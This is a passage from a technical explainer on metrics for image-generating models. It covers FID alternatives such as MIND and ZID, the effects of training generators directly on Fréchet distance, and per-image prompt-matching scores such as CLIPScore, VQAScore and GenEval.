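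The toy set also shows that density and coverage can be misleadingly high. If the one good image moves from 0.5 to 1.5, it lies inside four balls. Density rises to 80% and coverage to 100%, even though the other four generated images are as bad as before. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) correct density by shrinking oversized balls to the median radius and capping each image's contribution at 1. This gives 20% for the toy set with the good image in either position, which matches the one good image in five. They then divide by the value for the real images, so that a perfect generator scores 1. Their coverage score counts up to k generated images in each ball instead of stopping at one.

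### Basic tests that every pair fails

Each new pair of metrics comes with examples that the older pairs fail on. *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) collects these examples, adds some new ones, and tests six pairs of metrics on all of them. The data are artificial, so the right answer is known. For instance, one test moves a bell curve away from the real one, and another drops nine of ten clusters.

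They tested separately whether a metric broadly behaves as it should and whether it gets close to 0 or 1 in the extreme cases where it ought to. The counts below, tallied from their results, show how many tests each of the four metrics above passed.

| Metric | Behaves as it should (14 tests) | Reaches the right extreme (13 tests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 8 | 2 |
| Density | 8 | 8 |
| Recall | 5 | 4 |
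| Coverage | 5 | 7 |

Density and coverage are clearly better at the extremes, but they pass no more of the basic tests than the metrics they were meant to replace. A probabilistic version of precision did best of the twelve metrics, passing 9 of the 14 tests.

All twelve metrics failed to detect a large difference in one feature when many other features were identical, because their distances include every feature and the identical ones mask the one that differs. All twelve also failed to give the correct value, 0.2, for two high-dimensional cubes that share a fifth of their volume, and none stabilized once the samples exceeded 1,000 points. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can show whether a generator is good, as opposed to better than another one.

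Räisä and colleagues defend testing metrics on simple, artificial data such as overlapping cubes, arguing that a metric which fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't establish how often the failures matter for image features, which come from an encoder trained to make distances meaningful. They accept that an imperfect metric can be useful, and advise choosing one whose known failures don't arise in the data at hand. Salvy and colleagues developed their clipped versions partly in response to Räisä and colleagues' paper, and report that these versions do well on its tests.

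### MIND

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, return to a single number and to the picture of moving sand. The cost of turning one distribution into another is hard to compute in 2,048 dimensions, which is why FID replaces both distributions with Gaussians. In one dimension it is easy. Sort both sets of numbers, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and average the squared differences. The Monge Inception Distance (MIND) does this many times:

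1. Choose a random direction u in feature space.
2. Project every image's features onto it, which leaves one number per image.
3. Sort the real numbers and the generated numbers, and average the squared differences between the pairs.
4. Repeat for up to 1,000 directions, average the results, and multiply by 3d, about 6,000.

With unlimited images and directions, the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the coin and the standard normal, the value before scaling is 0.40, as given earlier.

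MIND's main advantage is that it needs fewer images. Berthet and colleagues took a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 pixels and tested how often each score distinguished the model's images from real photographs. MIND was reliable with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. The calculation was also over 100 times faster, excluding the time to generate the images. MIND has a smaller advantage over the other alternatives. MMD with a Gaussian kernel was about as good at putting five stages of training in the right order.

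They also tested whether MIND could be fooled. They took 4,096 copies of one image and altered the pixels to push the mean and covariance of the features towards those of real data. The changes weren't visible, but FID fell to 11% of its starting value, MMD to 12% and MIND to 31%. MIND fell the least, but the attack was designed against FID, so it doesn't show how much MIND would fall under an attack designed against MIND.

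The MIND experiments use only Inception features and include no human ratings. Berthet and colleagues present MIND's close correlation with FID as an advantage, since MIND needs only 5,000 images where FID needs 50,000. But MIND will probably also agree with FID where FID disagrees with people.

### ZID

Unlike the scores above, Chen's ZID ("Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic") tests whether the difference between real and generated images could be due to chance, and also gives the direction of that difference. It pools the two sets of images and measures the similarity of every pair. For each set, it then adds up the similarities between that set's own images, and it uses two combinations of these totals.

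- A weighted sum is high when both sets hold together more than random groups would, which happens when they lie in different places.
- The difference between the totals shows whether one set is tighter than the other. If the generated images are more alike than the real ones, they are too uniform, and if they are less alike, they are too spread out.

Chen measures similarity in three ways, with a wide Gaussian kernel, a narrow one and a ranking of neighbours. This gives six numbers, each expressed in standard deviations from what random labels would produce. He converts each to the probability r of a value at least that extreme under a bell curve, sorts them from smallest to largest, and computes

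ZID = −log( smallest of 6r₁/1, 6r₂/2, … , 6r₆/6 )

One very unusual number is enough to produce a high score, whatever the other numbers are. The test shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" several hundred times and recomputes the score each time. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true one. The noise images with the good FID scored 17.2, and none of 499 shuffles reached that score. Real photographs scored 0.86, with a p-value of 0.33.

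Chen tested whether the scores rise with the size of a fault by altering real CIFAR-10 features mildly and then severely, and counting how often each score was worse for the severe version (50% would be chance).

| Alteration | FID | KID | ZID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted average | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Less variety | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| Skewness | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Two humps, same mean and covariance | 55% | 59% | 83% |

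FID's 27% is worse than guessing. Each set had only 200 images, and a less varied set adds less sampling error to its FID. This reduction probably outweighed the increase in FID from the lost variety. KID's 61% for skewness shows that a score can be sensitive to a property in principle and still barely detect it at a realistic sample size.

ZID detected each of eight kinds of alteration in at least 70% of trials, while each of the twelve outside methods fell to 8% or lower on at least one. However, KID was better than ZID at detecting a shifted average, and FID was better at detecting missing categories (93% of trials against 85% when two of CIFAR-10's ten were gone). Chen chose the strength of each alteration in pilot runs so that the best methods would do well without being perfect.

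ZID's direction is useful for guidance. As Chen strengthened the guidance of DiT-XL/2, ZID's label changed from too spread out to too uniform. FID and KID can't distinguish these two problems because they have no direction.

Most of these results come from sets of 200 images with features compressed to 128 numbers. Chen checks ZID against known alterations and generator settings, not human ratings. ZID scores are comparable only at the same sample size, because the same fault gives a more extreme score as the sample grows. No generator matches its reference set exactly, so with enough images the p-value test should reject every generator.

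### Why FID survives

Despite these alternatives, *M3-Score* describes FID as still the most frequently reported metric in medical image synthesis, and *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite*, from November 2026, reports KID alongside FID. FID remains in use mainly because of the decade of comparable numbers that Dufour and colleagues mention. Building a similar record for MIND would mean rescoring older generators, which requires their weights or images. Berthet and colleagues chose the factor of 3d to put MIND on FID's scale and so "favor adoption".

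Older FID scores are less comparable than they look, because resizing, file formats and sample sizes can change them so much. But replacing FID would require most of the field to switch at about the same time, and there is no obvious candidate. KID corrects FID's sample-size bias but still uses the Inception features. CMMD agreed with human judgments in one study. ZID is the most broadly sensitive, but its scores can't be compared across sample sizes.

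Reporting several scores together takes little extra computation. Jayasumana and colleagues found that, for 30,000 images, calculating the Fréchet distance took 7 seconds and calculating MMD took 0.07 seconds. Generating the images takes most of the computation, and every score can use the same images.

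## What happens when a generator is trained to improve the score

Researchers have also trained generators to lower FID directly, as Chen did with his noise images. The generators' images mostly look better afterwards, but the score improves far more than the images do. The score is also no longer independent evidence of the images' quality.

### Changing FID without changing the picture

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, tested how much FID can change while the pictures look the same. For each ImageNet photograph, they computed the *gradient*, which gives the small change to every pixel that most quickly moves the image's Inception features away from their original values. They added faint random noise to the photograph, then took 100 such steps, keeping every pixel value within 1% of its range from the original.

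The FID between the photographs and their altered copies was 7,929, although people can't see the difference. With half the permitted change, it was 3,013. For comparison, a generator that normally needs many steps scores about 292 when limited to one, and the images it produces are unrecognisable.

The attack also works in reverse. Alfarra and colleagues started from random images and took 100 steps to bring each one's features close to those of a real photograph. The results still look like noise, but their FID to ImageNet was 1.05. Chen's noise exploited FID's summary of the features, since it matched only their mean and covariance. These images exploit a fault in the encoder, which gives each one nearly the same features as a real photograph, so KID, MIND or any other comparison of those features should also give them a good score.

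Their proposed remedy, R-FID, makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. It uses a version of Inception trained to classify images correctly even when they have been perturbed to fool it. With the 1% limit, the attack raised R-FID only to 4.5, less than the 16.7 produced by mild random noise. With a 3% limit, the changes were still faint, but R-FID reached 265, more than the 198 produced by obvious random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4.

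Nobody would submit these pictures as a generator's output, but they matter because generator training also follows gradients. Training a generator to improve its FID can therefore exploit some of the same weaknesses unintentionally.

### Turning the distance into a training loss

A *loss* is the number that training tries to reduce. FID can be used as a loss because every step in its calculation has a gradient. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, 2020) added FID to the usual loss of three GANs, computing it from batches of 128 generated images. The slow part is normally computing the square root of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. Because 128 images vary around their mean in at most 127 directions, the trace of that square root can be computed from a 128 by 128 matrix instead, which cut the time for each FID from about 12 seconds to 0.23.

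On CIFAR-10, the added loss improved one GAN's FID from 21.8 to 11.5, averaged over three training runs. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj also trained an existing generator further on FID and found that some images visibly improved, including one of a headless dog that gained a head.

This doesn't work for a generator that is already good. Yang and colleagues tried it on pMF-B, a small one-step generator related to MeanFlow, with batches of 1,024 images. Its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. A batch that small gives noisy estimates of the 2,048 means and the 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix. The sample-size bias described earlier may also have contributed, because it favors generators with too little variety.

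Computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step would take far too much memory and time. Yang and colleagues' solution, *FD-loss*, uses many images to estimate the distance but only a few to compute the gradient:

1. Generate 1,024 images and pass them through the frozen encoder.
2. Update a running mean of the features, and a running mean of their products, by adding 0.1% of the new batch's value to 99.9% of the old one. The covariance follows from these two.
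3. Compute the Fréchet distance between the running statistics and the fixed statistics of the real images.
4. Compute the gradient through the 1,024 new images only, treating everything older as a constant, and adjust the generator's weights.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* that the gradient of the Fréchet distance pushes each new image's features toward the point assigned to them by the optimal transport plan from the generated Gaussian to the real one.

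A queue of recent features can replace the running mean. A queue of 50,000 features reduced pMF-B's FID to 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the running mean. A queue of 500,000 did worse, at 1.22. Yang and colleagues attribute this to stale features from earlier versions of the generator, but staleness can't be the whole explanation, because features in the larger queue are about 240 steps old on average, while the running mean that worked best has an average age of about 1,000 steps.

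With longer training, the largest version, pMF-H, went from an FID of 2.29 to 0.72, less than half the 1.68 of real validation photographs.

### Dividing by the distance of real photographs

Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that FID has stopped being informative, and propose a different measure. For an encoder φ, they divide the generated images' distance by that of the validation photographs:

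FDr(φ) = FD(generated, training photographs) / FD(validation photographs, training photographs)

Real validation photographs score exactly 1 with every encoder, so the ratios can be averaged even though the distances have very different scales. *FDr⁶* averages the ratios over six encoders: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP. The last two learned from images and their captions.

They then trained copies of pMF-B with different encoders in the loss. None of these copies used CLIP in training.

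| Encoder used in the loss | FID | Ratio with CLIP | Six-encoder ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

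Training on Inception features cut FID by three quarters but the six-encoder ratio by only a fifth. Training on SigLIP features cut the ratio by more than half but more than doubled FID, so anyone selecting by FID would have kept the original instead. Yang and colleagues report that the SigLIP version's images show better object structure than those of the version with the best FID.

Part of each drop comes from the trained encoder's own ratio. Excluding that ratio, training on Inception lowers the average of the other five from 16.0 to 12.9, and training on SigLIP lowers the average of the other five from 10.2 to 6.3. SigLIP still has an advantage, but it is smaller than it appears in the table.

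The choice of encoder also seems to matter more than the formula. Zhang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception features with six different ways of comparing distributions, and the six-encoder ratios all fell between 11.3 and 13.1. (They trained for 10 passes through the data and Yang and colleagues for 50, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.)

The six-encoder ratio also has problems. Yang and colleagues read a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far" from the training set, but it is a ratio of squared distances between encoder features, and nobody has shown that it matches perceived distance. The encoders also have very unequal influence on the average. For the original pMF-B, SigLIP and CLIP account for two thirds of the total, while Inception and ConvNeXt, each with a ratio just under 2, contribute little.

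### Do people prefer the images?

Yang and colleagues also collected 2,929 valid votes from 17 people. For each vote, a person saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category, without knowing where the images came from, and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie.

People preferred the trained generators to the original ones in all three families tested. Both grids in these comparisons started from the same random noise, so the preference wasn't due to luckier samples. Against grids of real photographs, the trained pMF-H did best of the three generators, but people still chose the photographs more often. Lower is better on both scores, so FID wrongly favors the trained pMF-H over the photographs (0.77 against 1.68), while the six-encoder ratio favors the photographs (1.00 against 1.89), as the voters did.

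This is good evidence that the loss can improve images in ways people notice, but it covers less than the encoder table. Every trained generator in the study used the combination of SigLIP, Inception and MAE, so the votes don't show whether people would prefer the SigLIP version of pMF-B to the Inception version, or even whether training on Inception alone helps. Nine images of one category also give little evidence about variety.

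### Gains that stay with the trained encoder

Training on Inception alone sometimes makes the other encoders' scores worse. JiT-B is a diffusion model that normally runs its network 200 times per image. After training with FD-loss on Inception features, it needs only one run, and its FID improves from 3.71 to 0.76, but its six-encoder ratio worsens from 15.65 to 22.48. The larger versions of JiT show the same conflict. Getting from 200 runs to one is an achievement, since the models produce nothing sensible in one run without this training, but someone who looked only at FID would conclude that image quality had improved too.

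Yang and colleagues also pushed the Inception-based scores to an extreme by training pMF-B with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and FID was 2.09, still better than the original generator's. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, and the six-encoder ratio rose to 50.66. Yang and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

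Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call the problem "Fréchet hacking". To show it in its simplest form, they left pMF-B unchanged and searched for one noise pattern that would improve FID when added to all its images. The best pattern is plainly visible and makes every image worse, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

The same thing happens gradually during training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of training on Inception features, JiT-B's Inception ratio improved by 29.4%, which would have looked like steady progress to someone tracking only FID, but its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%.

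Using several encoders reduces the problem without removing it. The figures that Yang and colleagues report for pMF-H before and after training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE can be averaged separately for these three encoders and for the three left out:

| Average ratio for pMF-H | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3, MAE (in the loss) | 7.65 | 1.09 | −86% |
| ConvNeXt, DINOv2, CLIP (left out) | 6.09 | 2.69 | −56% |

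The generator's images are almost as close to the training photographs as real photographs are when the distance is measured with the encoders used in the loss. They are still much farther away when it is measured with the other encoders, but that distance fell by 56%, which is far too large a drop to dismiss as hacking.

Gao and colleagues try to remedy this by adding an encoder that keeps changing. Training alternates, as in a GAN, between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance and updating the extra encoder to increase it by finding remaining differences. The encoder could increase the distance just by multiplying all its features by a large number, so the method rescales them to give the real images' features a variance of about 1 in every direction. Adding the encoder lowered the average ratio of the three left-out encoders from 8.45 to 6.03 for JiT-B, but only from 2.69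 to 2.50 for pMF-H. The evidence consists of such scores and sample images, so it is unclear how much of the difference people would notice.

The problem also occurs with losses that don't use the Fréchet formula. In *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) trained one-step generators with a loss that compares whole sets of features rather than means and covariances. A generator trained on an imitation of Inception's features got a better FID than one trained on features from a masked-reconstruction encoder (4.88 against 6.66), but its images looked substantially worse. With CLIP, which neither generator had used in training, the distances were 78 for the first and 26 for the second. Two other masked-reconstruction encoders gave better FIDs than the Inception imitation, 3.46 and 3.84, so training on the evaluator's features doesn't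 guarantee the best score.

### Generating scans of tumours

Medical imaging offers a more practical test, because the generated images can be used to train another model. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) used FD-loss to fine-tune generators that turn an outline of organs and tumours into a matching scan. They then used the generated scans as extra training data for a network that outlines tumours, and tested that network on scans from real patients. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 100% is a perfect match.

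| Extra training data | Liver tumours, LiTS dataset | Liver tumours, MCT dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.5% | 45.9% |
| Rotated, stretched and otherwise altered real scans | 44.9% | 60.8% |
| Generated scans, no FD-loss | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| Generated scans, FD-loss on Inception-v3 | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| Generated scans, FD-loss on MedDINOv3 | 52.3% | 64.5% |

MedDINOv3 is an encoder trained on abdominal CT scans. FD-loss helped on both datasets when computed with MedDINOv3, but when computed with Inception it made the generated scans less useful than using no FD-loss. Medical training alone isn't sufficient, since an Inception network trained on radiology images did slightly better than no FD-loss on LiTS (47.2%) and much worse on MCT (52.4%).

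The gains are probably somewhat overstated. Marshall and colleagues tried four encoders on each dataset and based their main results on the best one, apparently chosen using the same test scans. The LiTS test set also has only 15 patients. On brain MRI, FD-loss improved the overlap by one or two points, but simply rotating and stretching real scans did slightly better. Still, tumour outlines on real scans don't depend on the encoder in the loss, so overlap with them provides independent evidence, which a lower Fréchet distance can't once the generator is trained to lower it.

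### Why an encoder kept out of training is only a partial remedy

It is tempting to treat FD-loss as either a real advance or a way of cheating on a benchmark, but the evidence supports parts of both. People prefer the images, and scans made with a suitable encoder train better tumour detectors. At the same time, an FID of 0.72 from a generator trained to lower FID mainly shows that the training succeeded in lowering FID. Two of Yang and colleagues' generators have the same FID of 0.77, one trained on Inception alone and a larger one trained on three encoders, and their six-encoder ratios are 10.66 and 1.89. A leaderboard that mixes such generators with ones that never trained on FID isn't comparing like with like. (Translation systems have a similar problem when they choose their output with the metric that later scores it.)

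Scoring the generator with an encoder that played no part in training catches a generator that has merely learned Inception's quirks, as the CLIP results above show. It works less well when the two encoders are similar. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions, so if neither training task required an encoder to detect a certain fault, a generator trained against one could keep that fault and the other could miss it. Yang and colleagues suspect that some visible imperfections are missed by all six of their encoders. A Fréchet distance also compares only means and covariances, whichever encoder is used.

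Keeping an encoder out of training completely is also hard. Van Assel and colleagues describe many recent generators that use features from pretrained encoders earlier in their training, for instance to shape their internal representations. A reader therefore needs the generator's whole history to know which encoders are independent of it. Even an encoder that never enters the loss can influence the result through selection. Gao and colleagues tried four weights for their extra loss term, and their main results use the one that scored best on the left-out encoders. The effect is probably small with four candidates, but it grows as a field keeps whatever scores well.

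Researchers are already training generators on encoders used in the six-encoder ratio. Yang and colleagues proposed the ratio in April 2026 as a broader check than FID, but warned that it was no "north star". By August, *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) had reported an average reduction of 52.0% in the ratio for another kind of image generator, while acknowledging that the training used some of the same encoders. In September, Zhang and colleagues led their results with a new record of 1.45 for pMF-H, down from 1.89, using the same encoder settings as Yang and colleagues. The generator was trained on three of the six encoders in that average. An average over the other three would be more informative, at least until researchers start competing on that too.

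## Scoring a single image

Fréchet distances and their alternatives describe a whole collection of images, so they cannot be used to judge a single one. Scoring one image requires comparing it with something. For a program that sharpens blurred photographs, this can be the sharp original. For a text-to-image generator, there is only the prompt, and evaluators check images against prompts in several different ways.

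### Similarity to a target image

Comparing two images pixel by pixel works badly. Blur, for example, is obvious to people but changes most pixel values only a little. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) proposed LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares features from several layers of a frozen image classifier. Each layer produces a grid with a list of numbers at every position. FID uses features only from the end of its network.

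1. Pass both images through the classifier and keep the grids from several layers (five for the network AlexNet).
2. At every position, rescale the list of numbers to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers l of (1 / HₗWₗ) × Σ over positions of ‖ wₗ ⊙ (yₗ − y₀ₗ) ‖²

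Here y and y₀ are the rescaled lists for the two images, H and W are the height and width of the grid, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A lower distance means more similar images. In the standard version, only the weights w (1,152 for AlexNet) are fitted to human judgements.

To collect those judgements, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-pixel-square patch of a photograph and two altered versions of it. People chose the version closer to the original, usually in about three seconds. Five people judged each test example, and a metric's score is the share of them whose choice it matches. If four of the five chose the left version, a metric that also rates it closer scores 80%. A typical person would average only 68% on that example (0.8² + 0.2²), because people disagree with one another.

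| Agreement with people | Artificial damage | Output of real programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other people | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Pixel distance | 68.9% | 60.3% |
| AlexNet features, all weights equal | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| AlexNet features, fitted weights | 78.7% | 65.3% |
| AlexNet, whole network retrained on the judgements | 80.6% | 64.3% |

The real programs sharpened, enlarged or coloured images, or filled in missing video frames. On their output, LPIPS scores only about halfway between pixel comparison and human agreement. Zhang and colleagues hadn't expected the result in the last row. Retraining the whole network on human judgements made it better at judging artificial damage, but worse at judging real output, than the same network without that training.

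A low LPIPS distance supports the claim that an image is close to a given target, but a different image that is just as good will get a higher distance. If the prompt asks for a dog and the generator draws a different dog from the one in the target photograph, LPIPS counts the difference as error.

### Match to a prompt

CLIPScore needs no target image, because CLIP's two encoders put images and text into the same feature space. The score is

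CLIPScore = 2.5 × max( cos(image features, text features), 0 )

In practice the cosine ranges from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 rescales this to roughly 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.32, not an 80% match.

The original tests used captions for existing images, mostly photographs, not images generated from prompts. One test paired each correct caption with a copy that had a single noun swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". *CLIPScore* reports that the score favoured the true caption in 87.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The score did less well on news captions, which depend on knowledge from outside the picture.

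Suppose the prompt is "a red cube on a blue sphere" and the generator draws a blue cube on a red sphere. The picture has the right colours and shapes, but the colours are swapped. CLIP reduces the whole prompt to one list of 512 numbers before comparing it with the image, and that list may not record which colour belongs to which object. CLIP's training does little to encourage this, because the captions of two unrelated images usually differ in their words as well as their word order. If the list recorded only the words, "a blue cube on a red sphere" would produce the same list as the original prompt, and the wrong picture would score as well as the right one.

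CLIP is almost that simple on hard cases. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, tested it on Winoground, where each example has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. An evaluator passes an example only if it prefers the right caption for both images and the right image for both captions. People pass 85.5% of the examples, random scores would pass 16.7%, and CLIPScore passes 7.8%. CLIPScore can do worse than random scores by preferring the same image whichever caption it gets.

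### Asking a question about the picture

Lin and colleagues' alternative, VQAScore, uses a model trained for visual question answering (VQA), which takes an image and a question and produces an answer. The method turns the prompt into a question and reads off a probability:

VQAScore = P( "Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no." )

The model processes the image and the full question together, so it can in principle check whether the cube is the red one. Using the probability of "yes" as the score works better than using the answer itself. On one set of questions whose correct answer was "no", the VQA model LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 80% of the time. Those answers were nearly useless, but the probability can still separate a confident "yes" from a doubtful one.

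With Lin and colleagues' own VQA model, VQAScore passed 46.0% of the Winoground examples. They also used a set of generated images that people had marked as matching or not matching the prompt. A randomly chosen match outscored a randomly chosen mismatch 85.3% of the time with VQAScore and 49.1% of the time with CLIPScore, which is no better than a coin toss. (This measure is called AUROC.)

VQAScore does much worse on some kinds of fault. *FineGRAIN* (2025) used a threshold to convert the score to a yes or no and found that it matched human judgments on 57.7% of images on average. Where the prompt asked for written text, it matched on fewer than 30%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. *FineGRAIN* also found that, for certain faults, a model is more likely to classify an image as matching the prompt if it sees the prompt. This is a problem for VQAScore, which always includes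 the prompt in its question.

### Detecting and counting objects

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) breaks the check into parts that a person can inspect. Its 553 prompts fall into six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colours, positions, and two objects with different colours. The object names come from the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, because the detector was trained on COCO photographs.

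1. Run the frozen detector Mask2Former on the image. It returns a box, an outline and a confidence for each object it finds.
2. Keep detections with a confidence above 0.3, or above 0.9 for counting, where the detector otherwise reports too many objects.
3. Check that every requested object is there, and count the objects if the prompt gives a number.
4. For positions, compare the centres of the boxes.
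5. For colours, crop the image to the object, paint the background grey, and let CLIP choose among the possible colours.
6. Mark the image correct only if it passes every check.

GenEval score = (1/6) × Σ over the six categories of (correct images / all images in the category)

CLIP is much less likely to confuse the cube with the sphere here, because it processes one object at a time. Ghosh and colleagues collected five human judgements on each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with people 83% of the time, compared with 80% for CLIPScore with its threshold tuned to each category. Two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. GenEval's advantage over CLIPScore was largest for counting, at 22 percentage points.

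The GenEval paper also documents the method's failures. If an object has holes, the background showing through them can cause errors in the colour check. The detector can put overlapping objects of the same kind in one box, and it performs poorly on clip art. A pass is evidence that the requested objects are present, in the right number, colour and place. It doesn't show that they are well drawn, because GenEval can count people but can't check whether their hands have the right number of fingers.

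### How far GenEval drifted

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether GenEval still agreed with people after two years of better generators. They ran GenEval's prompts through eight generators released from 2022 to 2025, and three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. They collected 23,226 annotations, including those from a second round with longer, rewritten prompts. The table gives the results for the original prompts, and the calculation in its last column is explained below.

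| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap | Gap if GenEval always misjudged 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
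| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 12.9 |

Papers often claim progress based on gains of two or three points, so a gap of 17.7 points is very large. It also changes the ranking. People judged Gemini's images the most accurate, but Gemini ranks third on GenEval, behind Bagel.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to GenEval's detector and its copy of CLIP staying fixed while the images changed. In COCO photographs, a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. The detector recognised a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one drawn by Bagel a bench, so GenEval marked Bagel's image wrong even though a person would accept it.

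The change in how images look probably isn't the whole cause, because the gap would grow even if GenEval's error rate stayed the same. Suppose it always wrongly rejects 15% of correct images and wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect ones, close to the 17% disagreement measured in 2023. For a weak generator, the two kinds of error roughly cancel out. A strong generator produces few incorrect images to accept by mistake, so nearly all the errors lower its score. The last column of the table shows that a constant error rate alone would produce most of the observed trend. It can't explain why Gemini's gap is so much larger than Qwen-Image's when their human scores are almost equal. The look of the images is the likelier cause of that difference.

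The same assumption also implies that GenEval's passes and fails are not equally reliable. If 93% of a generator's images are correct, about 99% of GenEval's passes would be right, but 70% of its fails would be images that match the prompt. *EPIC* (2026) found something similar when it had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 images that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (83.7%), though this is another model's judgment, not a human's.

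Kamath and colleagues class the last four generators in the table as state of the art. With rewritten prompts, people accepted 94.8% to 96.7% of these generators' images, which leaves GenEval little to measure. Researchers still use it, and *RAISE* (2026) claims a record GenEval score of 0.94 for a method that repeatedly refines images. Gemini scored only 0.82 with rewritten prompts, although people accepted 96.7% of its images, so a score of 0.94 probably depends partly on producing images that suit the detector.

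### One question for each part of the prompt

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 harder prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Kamath and colleagues divide each prompt into *atoms*, meaning single objects, attributes, numbers or relations. This one has seven. Their evaluator, Soft-TIFA, asks a VQA model one question per atom and combines the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the right answers in two ways:

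share of atoms correct ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

whole prompt correct ≈ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The second formula, a geometric mean, lowers the score more for a single failure. If six atoms score 0.95 and the seventh scores 0.05, the first formula gives 0.82 and the second gives 0.62.

Soft-TIFA's geometric mean had an AUROC of 94.5% against human judgements of whether an image matched the whole prompt, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore using the same VQA model. It sorts images well, but its values are too high to read as success rates. Gemini scored 44.6, although people found only 31.0% of its images fully correct. One reason is that an image that clearly fails can still score well above zero, as in the worked example, where it gets 0.62.

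Metrics based on question answering can also drift. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three VQA models, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each agreed well with human judgments on generators older than itself, but less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement declined less, perhaps because a question about one object is easier to answer when a picture looks unfamiliar, but they expect it could drift too. They advise against using commercial models such as GPT-4o as evaluators, because companies can change or withdraw them, which makes results hard to reproduce.

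A generator's score also varies by chance. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, the geometric-mean score has a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.4 points. Averaging four images per prompt halves the standard deviation.

### Multimodal models as judges

Many recent benchmarks use a general multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text, to judge the image. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested 23 such models with questions about nearly 10,000 generated images and 3,000 real ones. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, beat the best of five human experts by about eight points, while most models scored around 60%. On the questions about an image's content, more than half of Gemini's lead over the best expert came from a single category that requires outside knowledge, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage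 at seeing what is in the picture.

Counting is a stricter test because people can check the answer on each image. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 6,240 images made by the generators Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, showing things such as chairs, traffic lights, drawers and clover leaflets. They gave 2,280 of these to several multimodal models. In one version of the test the model only counted, and in another it could also reject an image as impossible to count.

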